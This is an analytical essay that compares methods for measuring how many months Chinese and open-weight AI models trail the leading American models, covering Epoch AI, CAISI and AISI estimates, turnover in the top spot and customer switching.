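Academic groups soon tried the last step on much smaller budgets. In January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released TinyZero, which applied R1-Zero's approach to a model with three billion parameters. Its main task was Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations, check them and revise them, and the training cost less than $30. That figure excludes pretraining, because the team started from one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. TinyZero showed that this behaviour doesn't require a huge model or DeepSeek's own data, but not that the model could reason well about anything else.

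A few days later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) described s1, a 32-billion-parameter model made without reinforcement learning. They collected chains of thought for 1,000 questions from Google's Flash Thinking and trained another Qwen model to imitate them, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They also lengthened the model's thinking by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop early. With this method, s1 scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, above o1-preview's 44.6%, but its 59.6% on GPQA Diamond was far below o1-preview's 73.3%. Because s1 was trained on the output of an existing reasoning model, it shows how little training others needed to copy the ability to reason, but not whether a small team could have discovered it.

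Companies with more resources also needed less to build a reasoning model than DeepSeek's example suggested. Six weeks after R1's release, Alibaba claimed that a 32-billion-parameter model performed comparably to R1 (Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). DeepSeek had also used R1's training examples to teach six smaller models to reason.

### Did the opportunity close?

Amodei argued in the same essay that R1 had appeared at an unusual moment and was a poor guide to the future. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, he wrote, and every company was still at the early stage where raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Almost any company with a strong pretrained model could afford that. He called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models, and predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as the leaders raised their spending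 to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

DeepSeek's published costs support Amodei's account of why R1 was possible. A company that had already spent $5.3 million on V3-Base could easily afford another $294,000. One objection is that he treated R1 as little more than a copy of o1 and did not discuss R1-Zero. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong thread about his essay, cited the ARC-AGI benchmark team's view that R1-Zero mattered significantly more than R1. If a model can learn to reason without human solutions, a follower doesn't need to collect large numbers of them. But the follower still needs chips, hard questions and a reliable way to check answers, so the objection doesn't refute the argument about cost.

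OpenAI's next model, o3, is a better test of the prediction because OpenAI had scaled up its reasoning training tenfold before releasing it on 16 April 2025. If the opportunity to catch up had been closing quickly, open-weight models should have taken much longer to match o3 than R1 took to match o1.

An open-weight model probably matched o3 within eight months of its release, though the exact date is uncertain. In late May 2025, six weeks after o3's release, DeepSeek described an updated R1 as approaching o3 and reported a score of 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, where o3 had scored 88.9%. At the start of December, DeepSeek released V3.2 and claimed "GPT-5 level performance" for it, according to the United Nations University. GPT-5 is about three points above o3 on the ECI, so if the claim was accurate, an open-weight model had reached o3's level within seven and a half months. Both claims come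 from the developer, and R1's record shows that such claims can be somewhat generous. However, Epoch AI's independent estimate of the average open-weight lag in October 2025 was about three months, which would put the match with o3 in July.

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. By 27 November, an open-weight model, DeepSeekMath-V2, could do the same (Willison, 2025, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*). That four-month gap is about as long as the one between o1-preview and R1. The comparison slightly favours DeepSeek, because its model specialises in mathematics and solutions to the 2025 problems were public by November.

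Amodei was right that reasoning training would become expensive, but the followers were not soon left behind. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he predicted more cautiously that many companies would make models of R1's quality cheaply, while a smaller group, "including probably DeepSeek", would spend much more on stronger ones. This prediction has proved more accurate. Since o1-mini, every record on Epoch's index has come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, although other companies have followed within months.

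In the essay, he mainly forecast that the most powerful models would need millions of chips in 2026 and 2027, and that China might be unable to get them. Results from 2025 are too early to settle that. But in July 2026, Kimi K3 still trailed the frontier by only a little over four months, so a shortage of chips had not yet produced a lag of years.

Other advances may take longer to copy than the first reasoning model did. Its new training step was cheap, OpenAI had announced what kind of training it used, and programs could check the answers. If an advance required a new large base model, followers would at least have to repeat the pretraining. Ho allows about three months for a new training run, even if followers learn the method on release day. In practice, they also need time to work out what the leader did.

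## How is a lead measured in months, and why do the measures disagree?

DeepSeek-R1 came out 34 days after o1 and 130 days after o1-preview, and either figure could be called its lag. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch's index, between o1-preview's 135.8 and o1's 142.7, and no American model had exactly that score. The same problem arises with almost every follower, because the frontier rises in steps of a few points and an analyst has to decide when it passed the follower's level.

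### Three ways to turn scores into months

The most common method is to find the first leading model that scored at least as high as the follower and count the days between the two releases. This puts R1 34 days behind. It tends to understate the gap, because o1 scored three points higher than R1 and OpenAI already had an early version of o1 in September. Counting from the release of the last record-setting model that the follower beat overstates the gap. It puts R1 130 days behind, although R1 scored three points higher than the best public model of September 2024. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports both figures as a range and interpolates between them, which puts R1 81 days behind.

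Trend lines depend less on when individual models happened to be released. The analyst fits one line to the leaders' record scores and another to the followers', then measures the horizontal distance between them. Measuring a single follower's lag requires only the leaders' line. Epoch's line for reasoning models passed R1's score of 139.7 around 13 November 2024, which puts R1 68 days behind. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they also show whether a lag is growing, but acknowledges that they hide sudden breaks. The line can also be ahead of every public model. GPT-5 Pro had the highest score of any public model when OpenAI released it in October 2025, but it was 55 days behind Epoch's line.

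The quickest method is to divide the capability gap by the yearly rate of progress. When R1 came out, o1 was 2.95 points ahead, which is 77 days at 14 points a year. The result depends on the rate used. A gap of eight points equals about seven months at 14 points a year but 16 months at six, the rate for models without reasoning training. Because the pace changed in 2024, no single rate can convert a gap averaged over the years before and after.

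The table applies these methods to three followers, using Epoch AI's scores of September 2026. All lags are in days.

| Follower | Released | ECI | Since first higher record | Since last lower record | From leaders' trend line | Score gap at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 34 | 130 | 68 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 149.2 | 260 | 318 | 282 | 325 |
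| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.3 | 133 | 161 | 156 | 134 |

For Kimi K3, the methods agree to within a month because GPT-5.3 Codex, the last record-setting model to score below it, came out four weeks before GPT-5.4 Pro, the first to score above it. R1's figures differ almost fourfold because no American model set a record between September and December 2024.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 260 days behind OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out on 7 August 2025. The score-gap method gives 325 days, largely because GPT-5.5 Pro had come out the day before DeepSeek's model and raised the frontier by three points. If DeepSeek had released the same model two days sooner, the gap would have been 9.3 points instead of 12.5, and this method would have given 243 days. Another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had a shorter lag. It scored 151.0 and came out four days before DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 153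 days after a model first beat that score.

Errors in the scores matter as much as the choice of method. The interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score runs from 147.5 to 151.2. Across that interval, with every other score held fixed, the time since the first higher record could be anywhere from 157 to 318 days.

### Looking back and looking ahead

All of these are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. If the gap is g points, the leader gains r points a year and the follower gains s, then

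backward-looking lag = g / r

forward-looking lag = g / s

If the leader is eight points ahead and gains 14 points a year while the follower gains 10, the backward-looking lag is 6.9 months and the forward-looking lag is 9.6 months.

Analysts can measure the backward-looking lag today, but the forward-looking lag is a forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking lag between the American and Chinese trend lines at 6.1 months. Scaling01 also projected that the Chinese line would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched that model in April 2026, with a range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Lines fitted separately to Moonshot and Z.ai gave 8.6 and 8.8 months. The target was also uncertain, because Mythos Preview had no score on Epoch's index and scaling01 estimated one (161, with a range of 158 to 166) from Anthropic's own version of the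 scale.

Past lags can also mislead if an analyst dates them by the leader's release. Kimi K3 passed three American records that Moonshot's earlier models had not reached. Gemini 3 Pro had set the first 240 days before Kimi K3's release, GPT-5.2 Pro the second 217 days before it, and GPT-5.3 Codex the third 161 days before it. Because one release closed all three gaps on the same day, the later records were bound to show shorter lags. A chart arranged by the American release dates therefore makes Moonshot's lag seem to shrink from eight months to just over five.

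The same chart would leave out GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 because Moonshot had not matched them. By mid-August, GPT-5.4 Pro had already stayed ahead of Moonshot for as long as GPT-5.3 Codex did, and the gap was still open. In general, an analyst can measure a gap that opened in the last four months only if it closed within that time. An average that ignores open gaps will therefore show short recent lags even if followers are not speeding up. Dating each lag by the follower's release largely removes this bias, because a new model can close gaps of any age.

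Extending a line through past lags is even riskier. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to one benchmark index and projected that the open-weight lag would reach zero on the date in its title. The post also includes doubts about this forecast and repeats the exercise on 18 measures. Extended past that date, the line would put open-weight models ahead by a growing margin, and nothing in the fit explains why that should happen.

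### Why four months and eight points do not match

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points should take almost seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. The open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

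A follower can therefore count as having caught up when it is probably still behind. Suppose an open-weight model scores three points less than an old leader, and the difference has a standard error of two points. The open-weight model will come out ahead about 7% of the time, which is enough to count as having caught up, even though three points correspond to more than two and a half months of progress.

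When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The eight-point gap makes no allowance for error either, so the seven months it implies should be compared with six. The remaining one-month difference is small, since the gap's 90% interval of 7 to 11 points means six to just over nine months at the usual rate. Counting from the first higher record also shortens lags a little, as it did for R1.

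The 5% rule sensibly aims to avoid treating two equally good models as different because of noise. But it can only shorten the measured lag, and it does so more when the scores are less certain. Six months is therefore the better central estimate for that period, and four months is closer to the shortest lag the data allow.

Epoch AI used different rules for its other averages. In October 2025, it found a lag of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of seven points (0 to 14). It averaged over levels of capability instead of days, so levels that no open-weight model had reached did not count. It also ignored differences that were not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counted as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. A similar allowance explains how Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, briefly closed the gap in 2024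 despite scoring one or two points less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI treated any two scores within one point as equal when it compared the United States and China. Applying that rule to DeepSeek-V4-Pro reduces its lag from 260 days to 199. GPT-5 was only 0.8 points ahead, so the count starts from the next American record, two months later. The three averages also cover different periods. The rise in the open-weight lag from about three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind.

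### Why the choice of tests matters

The choice of tests can change the measured lead more than the choice of method does. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the release of the first closed model to reach the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on that index and was 2.2 months behind. The same kind of count on Epoch's index gives 8.5 months.

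Kimi K3's results show how such differences can come from what each index tests. scaling01 found the model 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Kimi K3 was strong at programming, and 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short programming problems and tests of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. But on FrontierMath, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement, but the 35 included no serious test of mathematics.

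The measured lead also depends on whether developers can see the questions in advance. In 2026 the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. The team set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, R1 crossed thresholds on several benchmarks that o1-preview had crossed first, and each gave a lag of 4.3 months. The team dated each lag by the open-weight model's release and counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, which left about 110 data points.

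Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the team rejected a threshold if an untested model would probably have changed the lag substantially. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the team overruled it in some cases, always to include a data point it had rejected.

Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both lags were shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and have grown since. The two groups share no benchmarks, so finding growth in both makes it more credible, although both results depend on the same models and the same judgements. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open-weight models made little difference to the results for the period after mid-2024.

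The team attributes this to open-weight developers training towards known tests. Some test questions may remain in their training data, or the developers may keep adjusting a model until its score on a particular test improves. Developers can't memorise private questions, but they can practise on similar ones. The team therefore suspects that the lag is longer on real work than even on private benchmarks. Closed developers also have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. The team calls this speculation, and its data don't directly measure real work.

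Several problems could make the private figure too high:

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers. A faulty set-up there can lower a model's score without anyone noticing.
- Some private tests were partly exposed to closed developers. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the ARC-AGI testers had to send questions through the developers' own services. If this raised closed models' scores, they crossed the thresholds too early.
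- The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky score. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky. This affects public benchmarks too.

The two groups also test different things. Many of the public benchmarks are exams or programming tests, while the private ones include puzzles, research mathematics and long tasks. The lag was longest on the three reasoning benchmarks, but all three were private, so the data don't show how much of that lag was due to secrecy and how much to subject matter. Only six of the 17 benchmarks, three in each group, had one independent evaluator running every model under comparable conditions. For some of the others, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, most scores came from the developers.

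Training towards tests probably explains part of the four-month difference, and these problems may explain the rest. R1's weaker results in outsiders' tests also suggest that public tests understate the lag, and Epoch warns that its own index may do so for open-weight models. If the private figure is right, the lag is about twice as long as public tests indicate, but still less than a year.

### Why percentage gaps say little about time

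News reports often give a lead as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. A percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how hard the test is for both models, so this figure doesn't by itself show that China has almost caught up.

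On any fixed test, the leader's margin eventually shrinks as models improve, even if nobody catches up. Two models eight points apart on the ECI are about seven months apart at the usual rate of progress. By Epoch's formula, models with capabilities of 141.4 and 149.4, four points either side of ARC-AGI's difficulty, should score about 31% and 69% on that test. If both then improve by 24 points, they should score 98.4% and 99.7%. The follower is still about seven months behind, but the gap in scores has fallen from almost 40 percentage points to about one.

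Percentages are no better on scales that have no ceiling. Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index was 3.2% lower than Claude Fable 5's, but the two values that fix the scale, 130 and 150, are arbitrary. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, Kimi K3 would have trailed by 8.2%, even though the gap in points and the lag would have been the same.

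## How long does one developer stay in front?

GPT-4 led the ECI for a year, longer than any later model. Epoch AI found that the second-longest run, by o1, lasted little more than three months. The median run is about seven weeks, but that figure counts every new record as a change of leader, even when OpenAI replaces its own model. On Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, the top model changed 17 times between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Only nine of those changes put a different developer in first place, while the other eight replaced one OpenAI model with another.

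Grouping the models by developer gives much longer runs:

| In first place | From | Until | Days | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 29 Feb 2024 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 9 Apr 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
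| Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 216 | o3 to GPT-5 Pro |
| Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 9 Jun 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 3 Sep 2026 | 86 | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| OpenAI | 3 Sep 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 | up to 67 | GPT-6 Astra |
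| Anthropic | 9 Nov 2026 | still first in late November | | Claude Fable 5.2 |

By June 2026, OpenAI had held first place for 1,020 of the 1,183 days since it released GPT-4, or 86% of the time. In the 21 months between the first reasoning model and Claude Fable 5, only Google took first place from OpenAI, holding it for 39 days in total.

The lead has changed faster since then. Claude Fable 5.1 led for a few days at most before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6 Astra then led for at most 67 days. It may have led for less time, because Globaia counts 12 changes between developers since GPT-4, one more than the table contains. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may have held the record for a while in the autumn, which would explain the extra change, or Epoch's new statistical model may have changed the order of some older models. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed ahead when GPT-6.2 Astra arrived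 on 17 November. Anthropic's lead was still far from secure, because by the end of that month Google also had a new model, Gemini Neon, and Zvi Mowshowitz called the feedback on it remarkably positive in *AI #196*.

Time in first place also differs from the competitive window, which is the time until a rival matches the record. OpenAI set ten records from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, and rivals took between six weeks and seven months to match them, with a median of three and a half months. For example, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Pro in first place after eight weeks, but no rival matched it for 18 weeks, until Claude Opus 4.7 came out. The longest window, seven months for o3, was partly luck, since xAI's Grok 4 scored less than 0.2 points below o3 after 12 weeks.

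### How much of the turnover is real?

Most of the 17 changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The old and new leaders' 90% intervals are clearly separate in only two cases, when o1-mini overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet and when o1 overtook o1-mini. Two models may still differ when their intervals overlap, but slightly different data could reverse their order. This has already happened with GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which Epoch AI scored at 161.3 and 161.0 in the table behind its July 2026 finding about GPT-4. By September, Claude Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 points. Whether Anthropic took first place in June therefore depends on which edition of the scores is used.

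If a new model had to beat the leader by at least one point to take first place, the lead would change 13 times instead of 17, and only six of those changes would be between developers. OpenAI's first run would last 15 months, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. But the median run for a single model would rise only from seven weeks to eight, so noise can't explain why models lose first place so quickly.

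Release dates also affect how many developers count as leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November with 65 points, according to PYMNTS. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra about 62 points and the previous leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, 60. If OpenAI had released the same model ten days sooner, it would have led the index for two days, and the count of leaders would have gone up by one without any developer's models being better.

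Anthropic's position in February 2026 also depended on timing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* warned that the model might lead only until Artificial Analysis finished testing GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released the same day. Claude Opus 4.6 never led on Epoch's index. It scored 0.1 points less than GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored higher than both.

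Two indexes can have different leaders at the same time. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's index in September, but at launch it was five points behind on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This is partly because the two models have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics tests but 164 on its programming tests, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Artificial Analysis also found Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on programming, 70 to 67. An overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a customer who mainly wants help with software.

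### Three developers at the top

The leader on Epoch's index changes often, but since GPT-4 it has always been OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In January 2026, The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that their models also held the top three places on the Intelligence Index. In November, the same companies held the top four. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) also describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three.

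The developers have not always been close to one another. Between the first reasoning model and Claude Fable 5, whenever Anthropic released a new best model, another developer had already beaten its score six weeks to five and a half months earlier. In August 2026, Google's highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was more than five months behind, but its Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index in early November.

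Three other Western developers, xAI and Meta in the United States and Mistral in France, have kept competing without reaching first place. The table shows their lags, measured in the same way from the date of the first record above each model's score on Epoch's index.

| Developer | Model | Released | First record above it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | o3 | 2.8 |
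| xAI | Grok 4.20 | Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | Aug 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | o1-mini | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Apr 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | Aug 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.9 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | o1-mini | 7.8 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Apr 2026 | o1 | 16.3 |

Small errors in the scores could change some of these lags considerably. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored only 0.2 points less than o1, and a slightly higher score would have cut its lag from 16 months to 13. Even so, Mistral has clearly fallen behind, and xAI's lag roughly doubled during 2026. In August, xAI and Meta were further behind than China's Moonshot had been a month earlier.

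These are lags on the day of release, and a developer's lag grows by a month for every month it releases nothing new. Meta released no stronger model for a year after Llama 4 Maverick. It was almost 19 months behind the day before it released Muse Spark, which cut the lag to less than five months. Meta has come even closer in programming. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra when Artificial Analysis tested each model in its own developer's coding tool. A developer can therefore fall more than a year behind and recover, so it is risky for the leaders to assume that a rival can't catch up.

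### Can a short lead bring lasting customers?

If rivals match each new model within a few months, customers might treat models as interchangeable and buy whichever is cheapest. Epoch AI argued in its review of 2025 that a developer would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. The developer would have to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

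Recent prices fit this argument. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, two and a half times its price for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 November, Anthropic cut the price of its Fable models from $10 to $8. Goel points out in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that this made Claude Fable 5.2 cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, also at $8. On the same day it released GPT-6.2 Sol, which Artificial Analysis found about as capable as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task. Within 11 weeks, a customer satisfied with GPT-6 Astra could therefore get similar results for about 85% less. The customer could do so without leaving OpenAI, so a developer can keep its business even when the price of a capability falls quickly.

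Some customers switch readily. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi won nearly a fifth of all usage within 12 months of releasing its first models in 2025, according to Gul. The food-delivery company Meituan released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 and was among the marketplace's top three by the end of the month. These figures probably exaggerate how easily the leaders could lose revenue, because marketplace users have chosen a place where models are easy to compare, and OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, not money. For example, Meta's Muse Ember, which PYMNTS describes as a model for repetitive tasks, costs $0.10 per million input tokens, so a customer could send it 80 times as much text as they could send to Claude Fable 5.2 for the same price.

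The alternative view is that customers keep using a product even when another developer's model moves ahead. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, partly agrees with both views in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. He thinks the leaders' advantage is shrinking, and expects people to use cheap models on their own machines for everyday tasks. But he expects them to keep choosing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for important, skilled work.

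The leading developers offer customers more than a top score. Anthropic advises customers to start with Claude Opus 5.5 for most programming and office work and to use Claude Fable 5.2 for harder problems. Claude Fable 5.2 can also hand simpler tasks to Anthropic's smaller models, which gives customers a reason to buy the whole range. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* similarly recommends Sol for everyday work and Astra for the hardest projects. Anthropic also rewarded loyalty when it launched Claude Fable 5.2, giving eligible subscribers one to three extra usage allowances depending on how long they had subscribed.

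Other arrangements make switching easier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud services, even though Google develops a rival model, Gemini. A company that already uses Google's cloud can try Claude without finding a new supplier, and can go back to Gemini just as easily.

Experienced users also don't always switch to the model with the higher score. In *AI #197*, from early December 2026, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. He was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, which was about three points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the Intelligence Index. He is only one user, and he tests new models constantly, so his choice is weak evidence about large companies with contracts.

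On this evidence, a short technical lead seems to let a developer charge more for a few weeks or months, while keeping customers depends more on staying near the front and having a good product. The evidence is weakest on whether customers would stay with a developer that fell well behind. xAI's six-month lag in August 2026 would be a useful test. If its business customers renew their contracts anyway, products matter more than the technical lead, and if they leave, even an established product can't protect a developer for long.

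## How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading American ones. Besides Epoch AI, two government bodies have published estimates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the spring (CAISI, 2026) and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company that releases its models' weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July, which covers only hacking.

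| Date | Evaluator | Comparison | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since 2023 | Average on the ECI | about 3 |
| Data to Dec 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | Average on the ECI | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January | Average on the ECI | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
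| Jul 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | Nine benchmarks in four fields | about 6; 4 in hacking |
| Jul 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models of January to September 2025 | Internal hacking tests | 6 to 10 |
| Jul 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and closed models | 70 hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
| Sep 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Questions on photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
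| Oct 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking version of the ECI | 6 to 7 |

The seven-month average for China includes a period before reasoning models when the lag was much longer. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when Epoch AI first recorded a Chinese model passing GPT-4.

Estimates of the lag for Chinese models and for open-weight models tend to be similar because American open-weight models have been weaker than Chinese ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, five points less than a Qwen model that Alibaba had released 11 days earlier.

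### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It then estimated each model's capability from its successes and failures on individual tasks, using the ECI's formula without the slope.

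CAISI gives the five fields equal weight. It reports capability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves half the time, Claude Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months older. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, since they put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The two sets of results differ mainly because of the tests. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. It was far behind on the other three, none of which DeepSeek had reported:

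- On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.
- On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.
- On a set of hacking challenges, it scored about 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

CAISI wrote PortBench and has never published it, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions CAISI used. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have trained on either, so the result fits the evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests. CAISI also chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

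Still, the estimate depends heavily on three benchmarks. The mathematics tests barely distinguished the models, because even the small GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 90% on each. Under equal weighting, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges each counted for a fifth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result. CAISI ran the model on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the rest of the score.

An eight-month lag is probably right for DeepSeek but too long for China as a whole. By Epoch's scores, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a similar lag, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same week, is only five months behind. CAISI called DeepSeek-V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, possibly because it had not evaluated Kimi K2.6.

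CAISI also has a stake in the answer. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and NIST, its parent agency, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspected a political agenda and pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant.

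CAISI's next assessment was more favourable to China, which counts against the idea that it is simply biased against Chinese models. In July, CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out of the second assessment, so the fall from eight months to six doesn't show that China was catching up. On PortBench, which CAISI used both times, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming ability, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

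### How AISI measured hacking

AISI's 70 tasks range from ones that a data analyst with little security training could attempt to ones that require more than ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. AISI also has models attack simulated computer networks. The one it describes most fully, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Breaking into it completely takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. Each model attacks this network ten times. AISI then finds the closed model with the most similar results and compares release dates.

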